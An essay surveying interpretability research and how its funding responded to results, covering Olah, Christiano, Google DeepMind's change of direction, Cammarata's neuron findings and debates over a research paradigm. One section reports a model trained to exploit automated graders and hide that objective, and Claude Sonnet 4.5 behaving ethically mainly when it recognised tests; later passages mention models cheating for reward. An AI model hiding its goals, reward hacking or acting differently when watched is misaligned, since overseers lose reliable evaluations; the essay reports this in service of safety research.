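Chris Olah was more hopeful than most, believing that people could come to understand a network completely. Evan Hubinger's *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (2019) describes his views when he led an interpretability team at OpenAI. Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, wrote it after long exchanges with Olah but warned that it was his own interpretation. Olah compared interpretability to running a compiler in reverse. A compiler turns code that people can read into machine instructions, and interpretability would turn a trained network back into readable code. The code might be as long as the Linux kernel, the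 core of a widely used operating system, but it would describe the network faithfully. Much other interpretability research aimed only to approximate what a network does in particular cases.

Olah also thought that a model's size affects how easy it is to understand. Very simple models are easy to understand because each number in them has a plain meaning. Somewhat larger networks are confusing, he thought, because they lack the capacity to represent the right concepts and use muddled ones instead. Stronger models have room for clearer concepts. He had found InceptionV1, an image model from 2014, easier to interpret than the older and weaker AlexNet. He expected this improvement to continue up to roughly human-level performance, after which models would start using concepts that are still clear-cut but alien to people. Hubinger thought this later decline might not happen if researchers had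 help from other AI systems.

If Olah is right, a funder who sees a method partly work on current models should expect it to work better on future ones, though most people would guess the opposite.

Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, had different reasons for not worrying about network size. In *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP* (2021), his response to Open Philanthropy's request for proposals that year, he argued that the main obstacle was that researchers almost never understood even a small piece of a network well, so it was too early to complain that their methods were slow. If nothing better turned up, he thought people could probably automate the exact steps a researcher takes, efficiently enough to apply them to the largest models. Explaining each piece would also teach researchers how to explain the next, and might eventually lead to a general algorithm.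 He doubted that computing power would be the limit. If it were, interpretability would be one of the easier parts of machine learning and should advance very quickly.

Christiano also said he would start to worry about scale if researchers had explained many small circuits and the work was not getting any easier or teaching them anything general.

Christiano's favourite piece of evidence was a study of neurons that detect curves in an image model. Setting these neurons to zero reduced the model's accuracy by 3.3%, and replacing them with a hand-coded curve-detecting algorithm recovered half of that loss. He thought replacing part of a network with something a person understands was the right kind of test. But he considered this result preliminary because the sample was small, a crude substitute might also recover half the loss, and curve detectors might be among the easiest neurons to explain.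 He wanted to see a replacement that worked at least as well as the original.

He also doubted Olah's theory about size, though he admitted that he had almost no hands-on experience. He suggested that as models grow, their most interpretable parts may become easier to understand while their least interpretable parts become harder, so average interpretability could still rise. He thought researchers should aim at the hard parts.

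Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in 2025 that complex systems resist this kind of explanation. Forecasters explain a storm with pressure and fronts rather than the movement of each air molecule. Similarly, an account of every part of a network with hundreds of billions of weights might be too long to help anyone, and a short one would have to leave things out.

In comparing networks with Linux, Olah accepts that the explanation may be very long. The main question is whether a person, or an AI system working for one, can check its parts separately. Programmers can understand the Linux kernel because other programmers divided it into modules for that purpose. Nobody divides up a neural network during training, and whether it ends up with parts that make sense by themselves is an empirical question. Christiano expected that it often would not. A single transistor in a computer takes part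 in so many unrelated calculations that asking what it represents makes little sense, and he thought neurons in powerful systems might be similar. He would settle for an algorithm that people understand and that performs as well as the network, even if no individual neuron has a simple meaning.

Olah has become less certain too. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes his later remark that much of a neural network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

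The objection from complexity applies to explanations of a network part by part. A funder who finds it convincing could still pay for probes and other methods that summarise the network's activity. Funders who doubt one kind of interpretability may therefore move money to another kind without reducing the total.

### Finding a planted objective, and a model that recognises tests

In 2019 Olah's team was already measuring its progress with what it called the auditing game. As Hubinger describes it, one researcher alters an image model, for example so that it labels any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. A second researcher must work out what changed using only interpretability tools, without looking at the model's mistakes. The first researcher knows what changed and can therefore check the second's answer.

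Anthropic ran a more realistic version with a language model in 2025. It trained the model to do whatever the model believed the automated graders in its training would score highly, and to hide this objective. Four teams who did not know the objective then tried to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth, which could question the model but had no access to its internals or training data, failed. This is good evidence that auditors with enough access can find a planted objective, but weaker evidence for interpretability in particular, because the successful teams could also search the training data.

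A later case at Anthropic involved a problem that nobody had planted. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, an essay by Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, uses it as its main example. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a 0% rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's usual tests. The result was misleading because the model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action when it thought it was in one.

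Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic responded by changing the model's activations. The method, called steering, starts with two prompts that differ in one respect, such as whether the situation looks like a test. Subtracting one set of activations from the other gives a steering vector:

v = h(test) − h(ordinary)

While the model is running, researchers subtract a multiple of this vector from its activations:

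h′ = h − a·v

where a sets the strength of the change. This made the model less likely to treat the situation as a test, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

Google DeepMind's team points out that altering a model's activations can have side effects, so researchers have to check that the alteration didn't cause the bad behaviour. But if the result holds, interpretability researchers repaired an important safety test while understanding very little of how the model works. The $50 million project in the invented example brought benefits only if it worked completely. Real projects can bring some benefits even if they only partly succeed, so the odds of complete success they need are lower than the 3% rule suggests.

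Sparse autoencoders, on which the field had spent years, did no better than a steering vector made from a single pair of prompts. A funder might conclude from this that interpretability works, but might also conclude that the cheap method works and the expensive one isn't needed.

### Google DeepMind changes direction

Google DeepMind's team reached something close to the second conclusion. It worked on sparse autoencoders for much of 2024, hoping they would turn any set of activations into something a person could read. That would have made many other interpretability problems far easier.

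At first the team judged its autoencoders by how accurately they reconstructed the activations and how few features they needed to do it. New designs improved the scores, and the method continued to work on the largest models. But perfect reconstruction, though ideal, was unrealistic, and nobody knew how much a given amount of error mattered. Google DeepMind now thinks it learned little about its central question in the first six months.

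The team learned more by testing the autoencoders on practical tasks. It expected a classifier built from a few readable features to hold up better than an ordinary probe on inputs unlike its training examples, but this was mostly false. Autoencoders also did poorly at unlearning, which means making a model forget chosen information. They were better at finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as that models keep track of which people and places they can recall facts about. When researchers already knew what they wanted to study, collecting examples of it and studying it directly worked better.

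In 2025 the team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority. It still considered them useful, but not useful enough to justify the field's level of investment. This follows the argument at the start of the section, but here the demonstration was discouraging and the money moved away.

Later that year the team gave up the wider goal of reverse-engineering whole networks. One of its stated reasons was disappointment with the progress of such work, both its own and other people's. It describes several obstacles:

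- Networks appear to spread concepts across many layers as well as many neurons.
- Sparse autoencoders leave a significant reconstruction error that shows no sign of going away.
- When researchers disable one part of a network, other parts can compensate, so the experiment gives no clear answer about what the disabled part did.
- Modern systems write long chains of reasoning, use tools and hold extended conversations, and all of this makes the process that researchers have to explain much more complicated.

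The team's other reasons were new opportunities, not failures. Newer models show more behavior relevant to safety, such as noticing tests or cheating to get a reward, so there are more useful things to study. Researchers have also become better at deliberately training a flaw into a model and then studying the model, already knowing what the flaw is.

In terms of the decision rule, the team lowered its estimate of p for reverse-engineering and raised its estimate of what the next-best project would return. Either change would weaken the case for the ambitious work. If the next-best grant in the invented example returned $3 million instead of $1.5 million, the project would need a 6% chance of success instead of 3%, even if nobody had become more pessimistic about it.

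The team now starts from a goal that would help the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human abilities across the board) go well. It then looks for a task on current models that would show progress towards that goal. If the goal is to stop models acting differently when they are tested, for example, the task might be to suppress this behaviour in one current model. Researchers try the simplest methods first, such as rewording the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning, probing and steering, and develop new methods only if these fail. The team also lets researchers explore out of curiosity, but aims to limit a first exploration to two weeks. After that, they must find a task to test their ideas on or move on.

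The team acknowledges that this approach has its own risk, because researchers can get good at the task without getting closer to the goal. For example, a lie detector that catches a model only when it writes "I should lie now" would do well on an easy test but miss a model that lies more carefully.

Google DeepMind's team prefers quick feedback partly because it wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and it gives particular weight to the possibility that artificial general intelligence is two to five years away. A funder confident of having thirty years could reasonably put more into reverse-engineering. The team cannot rule out that this more ambitious approach would succeed with more time and investment, and it doesn't want everyone to abandon it.

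The Google DeepMind team says its new approach is broader than mechanistic interpretability, and two of the methods it tries first, rewording prompts and reading written reasoning, are black-box methods. This makes the team's budget harder to classify, because the amount that goes to interpretability could fall while the total stays the same. None of this shows whether Google DeepMind now spends less on the team.

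### Cammarata's case that networks are legible

The ambitious approach regained some support in October 2026, when Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had spent years trying to untangle networks that were never badly tangled. He had helped create the view he now rejects by publishing, with Olah and others, the best-known evidence that neurons mix unrelated concepts, including an InceptionV1 neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

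He now thinks that this neuron detects a V shape, which a cat's pointed face and a car seen at an angle have in common. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron also responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. These cases help test the explanation, because one invented to link cats with cars would be unlikely to get them right. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as the common feature.

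His general explanation for such neurons is recursive generalisation, in which a neuron that detects one thing comes to detect related things during training. One neuron in a language model began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final result might think that the neuron combined unrelated things. Under superposition, the things really are unrelated, and they share a neuron because they rarely occur together. The difference matters for research budgets because researchers can study the neurons directly if recursive generalisation is the main explanation, but first need a sparse autoencoder or something like it if superposition is.

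To test this, Cammarata retrained InceptionV1. He could easily interpret almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer. After he added design improvements that other researchers had since developed, keeping the model's size and training data the same, he could easily interpret 99–100% of them. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them largely interpretable. The small versions had broader concepts, such as one neuron for all cars, and the large ones had separate neurons for many kinds of car. This supports Olah's optimism but not his theory about why mid-sized networks are confusing, because Cammarata's small networks also lacked capacity but learned coarse concepts instead of muddled ones.

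The evidence on language models is less settled. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an openly available model, Cammarata treated each neuron's strongly positive and strongly negative activity as two separate "poles". He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, another 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI had found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

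The 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable, as thezvi points out, because the earlier project studied GPT-2 XL, a much older model. Hindustan Times reports a closer comparison, in which Cammarata returned to GPT-2 XL and found that about 70% of a random sample of 500 of its 307,200 neurons have one main meaning. A sample of that size should be accurate to within about four percentage points. Because the model is the same, the rise from 1.7% to 70% must come from better tools, a looser standard or both, rather than better training. Cammarata says the percentages depend on how much weak activity one counts and on what one considers a single thing, and he offers them only as a rough guide.

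Goodfire published firmer tests in November. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. First they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations each time the model ran. The model's average error in predicting text rose by only 2.9%, so most of the work was being done by the strongest few. They then had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they studied and checked whether the descriptions were any use:

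| Test of the descriptions | Result |
|---|---|
| Predicting whether the neuron fires on a passage, against random text | 95% accuracy |
| Standing in for the neuron when it fires strongly | Repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing it |
| Writing new text to make the neuron fire | Stronger firing than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens (words or parts of words) |

The second test resembles the one Christiano praised in 2021, in which a substitute for the curve detectors recovered half of the lost accuracy. The two percentages measure different things, so the difference between 50% and 73% doesn't show progress. But AI agents now do much of the work of explaining neurons, as Christiano expected. The 95% is less impressive than it looks, because telling relevant text from random text is fairly easy. The description "sports" could pass that test for a neuron that responds to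 one tennis player. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons combine unrelated meanings.

Two researchers outside Goodfire found something similar. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what makes each neuron fire and what it adds to a model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B fires for both a password-cracking tool and a Gospel, and each time it contributes the name "John", for John the Ripper and for the Gospel's author. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron could still contribute unrelated concepts at different times. The work came from Anthropic's fellowship programme, and Anthropic owns a small stake in Goodfire, so it is not completely independent. But Anthropic has no obvious reason to want Cammarata to be right, since its own researchers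 did much of the work on the rival approach.

### Praise from outside the specialty

Some of the strongest praise came from OpenAI. Thezvi quotes Dean Ball, who called the day of publication possibly one of the most important in the history of deep learning, and an employee known as roon, who expected people to remember it as a major moment in scientific history. Evžen Wybitul noticed that in his social media feed, OpenAI staff who don't work on interpretability were ecstatic, while interpretability researchers thought the post was fine.

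Several researchers were more critical. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) summarises MIT Technology Review's interviews with Cammarata and some of his critics. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch that left the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture". He also thought Cammarata was too lenient in judging that a neuron had a single meaning.

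Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% may both be reasonable, because they measure different things. Cammarata's figure is about recognising the individual parts of a network. To predict what a model will do, a researcher also needs to know how millions of neurons combine. In Hindustan Times, Nanda gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that, when it fires together with one for socks, forms part of a plan to take over the world. A researcher couldn't infer the plan from descriptions of the two neurons.

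Cammarata would reply that understanding builds on itself. Explaining one neuron narrows down what its neighbours could be doing, as in a crossword, so it may be easier to understand the whole network than to pick out only the parts that matter for safety. He marks his strongest claim, that this could be most of what interpretability needs, as highly speculative. The published tests so far cover individual neurons and small circuits. They support his view that researchers can study neurons directly, but they don't yet show that doing so lets anyone predict a large model's behaviour.

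The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work during the company's talks with Goodfire. Altman's opinion is among those that matter most for funding, so his interest may be a better guide to future funding than Nanda's doubts, even if Nanda is the better judge of the research.

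### Did the money follow?

If funding follows demonstrations, the large payments should come after the encouraging results. The order of events is less tidy.

| Date | Research and opinion | Money and agreements |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Christiano urges detailed study of small pieces | Open Philanthropy includes interpretability in its call |
| August 2024 | | Goodfire raises $7 million |
| 2025 | Anthropic's auditing game; Google DeepMind cuts back sparse autoencoders | Goodfire raises $50 million (April) |
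| Late 2025 | Google DeepMind gives up ambitious reverse-engineering | |
| February 2026 | | Goodfire raises $150 million |
| Summer 2026 | | OpenAI holds talks with Goodfire |
| September 2026 | | Resect AI raises $25 million |
| October 2026 | Cammarata's essay | |
| November 2026 | Follow-up tests by Goodfire and by Shone and Dunlap | OpenAI signs an agreement with Goodfire |

Goodfire raised its largest sum a few months after Google DeepMind's team, one of the field's leading teams, announced its disappointment, and eight months before Cammarata's essay. Goodfire's investors may have disagreed with that team. They may also have been betting on useful products, for which partial understanding could be enough. In *on optimism for interpretability*, Goodfire argues that progress is achievable and points to the circuits and structure that researchers have already found, but it is not a neutral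 judge because it raises money on this belief.

OpenAI's interest in Goodfire also came before the essay. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that the talks took place while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand security breaches that its own AI had caused, which is another explanation for the talks. The essay's publication date doesn't completely rule out an influence from Cammarata's results, because Roon had heard about them from him privately and Altman may have too. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* dates the agreement to 16 November, a month after the essay, so the essay could have helped the discussions along but came too late to have started them.

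There is also little sign that doubt kept all funders away before the results improved. Hubinger records that in 2019 Olah expected neuroscientists and systems biologists who moved into interpretability to be able to get funding. Olah thought the field then lacked researchers and academic recognition more than money.

Doubt about whether networks can be understood has affected which kinds of interpretability research get funded more clearly than how much funding the field receives. Open Philanthropy set a high bar for funding work on inherently transparent networks in 2025, partly because of such doubt. Google DeepMind's team moved its researchers away from sparse autoencoders and then away from reverse-engineering. In both cases, a judgement about feasibility redirected effort within AI safety research, and there is no evidence that it reduced the total. Cammarata's more optimistic essay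 could also redirect effort, from sparse autoencoders to neurons, without increasing the field's funding.

Funding also influences demonstrations, because they cost money. Cammarata spent many months studying neurons at a venture-funded company, and Anthropic paid for the auditing game. More funding should produce more striking results even if funders ignore them. If results and funding rise together over the next few years, that alone won't show that the results persuaded anyone to pay.

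## Whether the field has an agreed research paradigm, and whether funders need one

Interpretability researchers disagree about what would count as success as well as how likely it is. Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be reasonable only because nobody has settled what it means to understand a network. Many people call the field "pre-paradigmatic" for reasons like this, and the label suggests why funders might hold back:

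1. Interpretability researchers do not share problems, methods and standards of success.
2. Without these, funders cannot easily compare proposals or build on results they have already paid for.
3. Funders therefore give less than they would to a settled field.

Researchers dispute the first step. The third is doubtful too, because some funders are paying to settle the field's disagreements.

### What Kuhn meant by a paradigm

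The idea of a paradigm comes from *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), by Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science. Jang, in *Why AI research needs the philosophy of science*, describes a paradigm as a shared framework of concepts, methods and standards that defines what a field accepts as legitimate work. Researchers who share a paradigm spend most of their time using it to solve puzzles, which Kuhn called normal science. Results they cannot explain, called anomalies, build up until the field enters a crisis, in which researchers question its basic assumptions and try new theories. Normal science resumes once most researchers have settled on a new paradigm.

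A young field has not yet entered this cycle. One of Kuhn's examples was the study of electricity in the early 18th century, when there were almost as many theories as experimenters. After Benjamin Franklin's work gave the experimenters a common theory, they could stop arguing about foundations and build specialised equipment to study a few effects closely. If interpretability research is like electricity research before Franklin, a funder might reasonably put off the largest and most specialised projects.

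Kuhn thought that research in a field without a paradigm amounts to gathering facts more or less at random, and *Mech interp lacks good paradigms* applies this to interpretability. The essay describes hypothetical researchers studying something that activates more when a system is warmer, but also when two gases mix. Because they lack the right concept, they conclude that it responds to unrelated things. The concept they need is presumably entropy, which rises in both cases. Cammarata's explanation of the cat-and-car neuron, that it detects a V shape, also uses one concept to explain responses that seem unrelated.

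### The case that the field has no paradigm

A shared paradigm would give researchers common problems to work on, but Sharkey and colleagues divide interpretability into three lines of work with different questions. The first is how to build models that people can understand from the start. The second is why a model made a particular decision, such as refusing a loan. The third, mechanistic interpretability, is about how a model solves a whole class of problems. Even mechanistic interpretability has five practical goals: monitoring models for dangerous reasoning, changing how they work, predicting what they will do, improving their training and performance, and extracting knowledge that people don't have. A method that helps with one goal may not help with another. For example, a probe can monitor a model for one kind of misbehaviour without helping anyone predict what the model will do in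 a new situation.

The methods also have different starting points. Reverse engineers divide the network into parts and then ask what each part does, while concept-based researchers start with a concept, such as honesty, and look for the part that corresponds to it. Reverse engineers must also decide which parts to use. Sharkey and colleagues rejected neurons, whole layers and attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text) as natural units, and thought the existing alternatives lacked solid theoretical foundations. A year later, Cammarata and others were arguing for returning to neurons.

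Sharkey and colleagues define understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. This standard doesn't help a reviewer choose between very different achievements. For example, one researcher might achieve a practical goal by steering a model with a single vector while knowing very little about the mechanism. Another might explain a small circuit completely but have no practical use for the explanation.

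Saphra and Wiegreffe trace some of the disagreement to history rather than science. Researchers in natural language processing had been publishing analyses of neural networks since 2016. Their workshop, BlackboxNLP, began in 2018 and quickly became one of the most popular at the field's main conferences. Olah introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020, when he was studying image models. He wanted to distinguish his work on circuits from saliency maps, then the dominant method for images, which were drawing growing criticism. His approach was new to people who studied images, but when his group turned to language models in 2021, it entered a field where others already had similar aims and methods.

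The two communities had little contact. Until mid-2023, the newcomers shared most of their results on blogs, forums and chat servers, and at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed formal publication because they feared it would speed up dangerous AI. Many established researchers didn't know this community existed, and the newcomers may have taken their absence from the forums as a lack of interest. Reading lists in popular introductions to mechanistic interpretability often left out work from before 2021 or 2022.

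Activation patching shows how confused the boundary of mechanistic interpretability became. Researchers using this technique copy activations from one run of a model into another and see whether the output changes. In a popular guide, Neel Nanda classified the technique as mechanistic interpretability, but not the 2022 paper he credited for it. Two other groups had already used the technique on neural networks in 2020. Nanda's guide distinguished the mechanistic community by its culture and "research taste" rather than by a strict technical definition.

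This history is good evidence of poor communication but weaker evidence that the field lacks a paradigm. Two groups that independently arrive at the same methods and have the same arguments about correlation and causation may have more in common than they realise.

### The case that it inherited one

Lee Sharkey, who led the review of open problems in interpretability, also wrote the best-known argument that the field has a paradigm. In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025), he argues that it took nearly all its concepts, methods and standards from computational neuroscience and connectionism, the older tradition of modelling the mind with networks of simple units.

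Interpretability takes from neuroscience the ideas that a network represents things and that it spreads a representation over many units. Interpretability researchers often study a neuron by collecting the inputs that activate it most, much as David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel studied individual brain cells in 1959. Disabling part of a network to see what changes resembles cooling or burning part of a brain. The two fields also have similar standards for a publishable result. Neuroscientists reported a human brain cell that responds to Jennifer Aniston in 2005, and interpretability researchers reported an artificial neuron that responds to Donald Trump in 2021.

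Within this paradigm, Sharkey identifies smaller ones, which he calls waves.

| Period | What counted as a contribution | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First wave, about 2012–2021 | Showing that networks contain structure people can interpret | Many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things |
| Second wave, from about 2022 | Splitting activity into features, mainly with sparse autoencoders | Features proved hard to define, and results on practical tasks were mixed |
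| Possible third wave | Not yet settled | Not yet known |

He thinks the second wave entered a crisis in 2025, particularly after Google DeepMind's disappointing results with sparse autoencoders. One anomaly is feature splitting, where a small autoencoder might find one feature for mathematics and a larger one might find separate features for algebra and geometry. The small one misses features, but those in the large one are not basic units, so researchers can't tell which size is right. It is also unclear what it means for one feature to extend across several layers. Researchers have proposed partial solutions, but these don't fit together.

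Sharkey's preferred way forward is parameter decomposition. Where a sparse autoencoder splits a network's activations, parameter decomposition splits its weights into a sum:

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ

Here θ is a list of all the network's weights, and each P is a list of the same length. Researchers look for P's that sum exactly to θ. Each P should be as simple as possible, and any one input should need as few of them as possible. If one P stores the fact that the sky is blue, removing it should make no difference on inputs unrelated to the sky. Requiring an exact sum should prevent an explanation from silently leaving parts out, although a P could still be too complicated to understand. Sharkey says the method isn't yet scalable or robust enough to show that it solves the anomalies in practice.

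The main weakness of Sharkey's argument is that its conclusion depends on which larger field interpretability is placed in. He admits that this choice is subjective, and that interpretability could well be pre-paradigmatic as a branch of machine learning, where it still has to establish agreed facts and practices. A reader with a background in neuroscience replied that researchers in almost every science disable or stimulate parts of what they study, so some of the similarities between interpretability and neuroscience prove little. Even if interpretability did inherit a paradigm from computational neuroscience, that paradigm may be of little use to a funder, because Sharkey thinks computational neuroscience has made limited progress.

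Another researcher, Adam Shai, asked whether people would do anything differently depending on who was right. He suspected that most people who call the field pre-paradigmatic mean only that it lacks a good paradigm. Sharkey was not sure the question had practical consequences. He or another participant in the discussion could agree that the field lacked good paradigms without giving up the historical claim.

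Funders can mostly ignore the dispute over the word "paradigm", because reviewers face researchers who disagree about basic units and standards whether interpretability has no paradigm or has one in crisis. The distinction matters more when funders choose what to support next. A funder who accepts Sharkey's account of a paradigm in crisis would look for projects that resolve known anomalies, while one who thinks the field has barely begun might support ideas much further from current work.

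### Whether there has to be one right answer

The disagreement about units looks less serious if, as *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues, a network has no single correct division into parts. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs, cells and molecules without asking which level is the true one, and a part at one level often has its own mechanism at the level below. Similarly, one way of dividing up a network might be best for controlling its output and another for detecting deception. On this view, feature splitting may not be an anomaly, because small and large autoencoders could both be useful, at different levels of detail.

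Williams and colleagues also find that researchers use "feature" to mean either something inside the model, such as a neuron or a direction in its activations, or the thing in the world that this represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call these the vehicle and the content of a representation. Two researchers who say they study features may therefore be asking different questions, one about what a model represents and the other about how it stores it.

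If they are right, waiting for researchers to agree on one unit would be a mistake, because good research might never produce that agreement. Funders would still need a way to tell useful divisions from useless ones. Williams and colleagues suggest judging each division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, but this doesn't settle which tests to use.

### How disagreement could hold money back

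If reviewers cannot compare proposals, a good field may go unfunded. Suppose ten interpretability projects each ask a philanthropy for $1 million. One will bring benefits worth $10 million and the other nine will bring nothing. As in the earlier example, $1 million spent elsewhere returns $1.5 million. (These figures are invented.) If reviewers cannot tell which project is the good one, each has an expected value of 0.1 × $10 million = $1 million. That is less than the money would return elsewhere, so the philanthropy funds none of them.

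Now suppose that reviewers agree on a test that rules out five of the bad projects. Each of the remaining five is worth 0.2 × 10 = $2 million, and the philanthropy funds all five. It comes out

10 − (5 × 1.5) = $2.5 million

ahead, before paying for the test. Its spending on interpretability has risen from nothing to $5 million, although the projects are the same.

With a perfect test, the philanthropy would do even better, because it would fund only the good project and come out $8.5 million ahead. But it would then spend just $1 million on interpretability. Clearer standards can therefore raise a field's funding up to a point and lower it after that, unless the good results also attract more good proposals.

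Open Philanthropy's doubts about judging proposals for inherently transparent networks had a similar effect in 2025. But those doubts concerned only one of 21 topics, and Open Philanthropy was willing to judge proposals on the others.

Disagreement also makes results harder to combine. One of the best-known language model circuits explains how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Ann and Bob left, Bob gave the keys to" with the name "Ann". Martian, an interpretability company, points out that the explanation doesn't extend to pronouns in realistic text. Researchers who studied how a larger model called Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions recovered only part of the explanation, and even that broke down when they changed the task slightly. Each study may be good, but a funder who pays for several of them gets separate findings that don't combine into a larger one.

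Funders sometimes pay for the same finding twice. Saphra and Wiegreffe quote Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, complaining that one well-known paper had ignored about five years of research on its topic. Others accused the newer community of reinventing existing tools. Researchers could avoid much of this waste by reading earlier work more thoroughly, even if the field never agreed on a theory.

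### Academic credit and the journal Distill

University researchers also need recognition for their work. According to *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Olah thought in 2019 that the machine learning field made this difficult for interpretability researchers. Hiring, promotion and tenure depended on conference papers, which reviewers judged mostly by whether a model had set a new benchmark record or, less often, by whether the paper proved a theorem. A researcher who carefully explained an existing model might therefore have nothing to show a hiring committee.

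Olah's remedy was Distill, a journal he helped to found, which ran from 2016 to 2021. It published explanations and visualisations of machine learning, with interactive diagrams that a printed paper could not include. He called it an adapter because it would turn this kind of work into publications that universities recognised. Distill also published the series of articles in which he introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability".

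Distill stopped publishing in July 2021. In a statement drafted by Olah, Cammarata and two others, its editors said they had abandoned the theory behind the journal (Distill, 2021). They had found that open-minded institutions took good articles seriously wherever they appeared, and that publication in Distill did not sway conservative ones. They also no longer thought that the lack of a journal was the main obstacle to such articles, which took a great deal of effort and an unusual combination of scientific and design skills to write.

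The editors were volunteers who provided more than 50 hours of help on some early articles. They also had to reject some of the people they had helped, and critics accused them of using the journal to promote their own work. Several editors burned out. Topos Institute's *Distilling Research at Scale* (2025) attributes Distill's closure largely to burnout and finds that the journal has had no successor.

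A grant to pay editors might have dealt with the workload, but it would not have persuaded the conservative institutions. The editors' experience suggests that philanthropies cannot easily buy academic recognition for a field by founding a journal.

Interpretability as a whole grew despite lacking a recognised unit of credit, though the lack may still matter at universities. In 2024, Saphra and Wiegreffe described it as a subject that students were eager to join, and by then the newer community had begun publishing at academic conferences. The field probably grew partly because AI companies and philanthropies had started paying researchers directly. Someone employed by Anthropic can publish on the company's website and doesn't need a tenure committee's approval.

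### Where new researchers came from

One of Olah's two ideas for increasing the number of interpretability researchers was to recruit people already in machine learning. He thought they might like a subject where they could do important work without a large company's computing power and could expect impressive results within a few years.

The other was to recruit neuroscientists and systems biologists, who study how large numbers of biological parts work together. They already knew how to trace a circuit and how much evidence is needed to support a claim about one. They would also find experiments much easier, since a researcher can record every neuron in an artificial network and repeat a test as often as needed.

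This second group seems to have been smaller than he hoped. Sharkey is surprised that so few neuroscientists have tried to understand language models or other interesting networks, given how similar the methods are. Saphra and Wiegreffe say many of the newcomers came from outside language research, or outside machine learning altogether, because they had heard arguments that AI could threaten humanity's existence. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, has been an important route into the field since 2021.

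People who joined the field because of a shared worry about AI didn't need a shared paradigm to do so, but the same worry could lead them to leave. Saphra and Wiegreffe warn that the AI safety community might one day turn away from mechanistic interpretability and take some generous funding with it. They expect many others to continue out of scientific curiosity.

### Why an unsettled field can attract money

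Disagreement about foundations can make a field more attractive to some funders. Olah thought that interpretability had plenty of "low-hanging fruit", meaning undiscovered results that would be fairly easy to get. In Sharkey's first wave, simply showing that a network contained interpretable structure was a contribution. A small grant can produce significant progress in such a field, while in a mature one the easy results have already been found and progress may require a large team.

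Easy results also run out. Another example of an interpretable feature would have been worth publishing in 2020, but it would not resolve any of the anomalies Sharkey lists for 2025.

Some funders want to help settle these questions. A $1 million project that produced a test the whole field adopted could improve every later grant, including those from other funders. Most of the benefit would go to others, so we should expect philanthropies to pay for such work more readily than investors would.

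Investors have also funded interpretability work despite the lack of an agreed paradigm. Goodfire's funding rounds of April 2025 and February 2026 both came after the disappointing results that, in Sharkey's view, put the field into crisis. His post invites researchers interested in parameter decomposition to apply to work with him at Goodfire, so some venture money supports the search for a new approach. The company's investors may not care about paradigms, since a product can work before researchers agree why.

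### Schmidt Sciences pays for proof on deception

In 2026 Schmidt Sciences, which had commissioned the review of the field's open problems, offered two kinds of support for interpretability. The larger was a call for proposals, with grants of $300,000 to $1 million each for detecting deceptive behaviour, steering models towards truthfulness and applying these methods in practice.

Schmidt Sciences asked for tools that do better than methods with no access to a model's weights, and that work in realistic conditions as well as on academic benchmarks. It did not ask applicants to adopt any particular theory of how networks work. It would also consider negative results, such as evidence that ordinary retraining consistently beats steering methods based on interpretability. It excluded research on improving sparse autoencoders unless the research measured the effect on monitoring or steering.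 It also excluded work on predicting how a model will behave in new situations, one of the five goals in the 2025 review, unless the work also addressed deception.

The call was a pilot, and Schmidt Sciences said that signs of meaningful progress "may unlock a significantly larger investment in this space". This is unusually direct evidence about a funder's willingness to fund the field. The amounts were modest for Schmidt Sciences, whose separate call on trustworthy AI, open at about the same time, offered up to $5 million per project.

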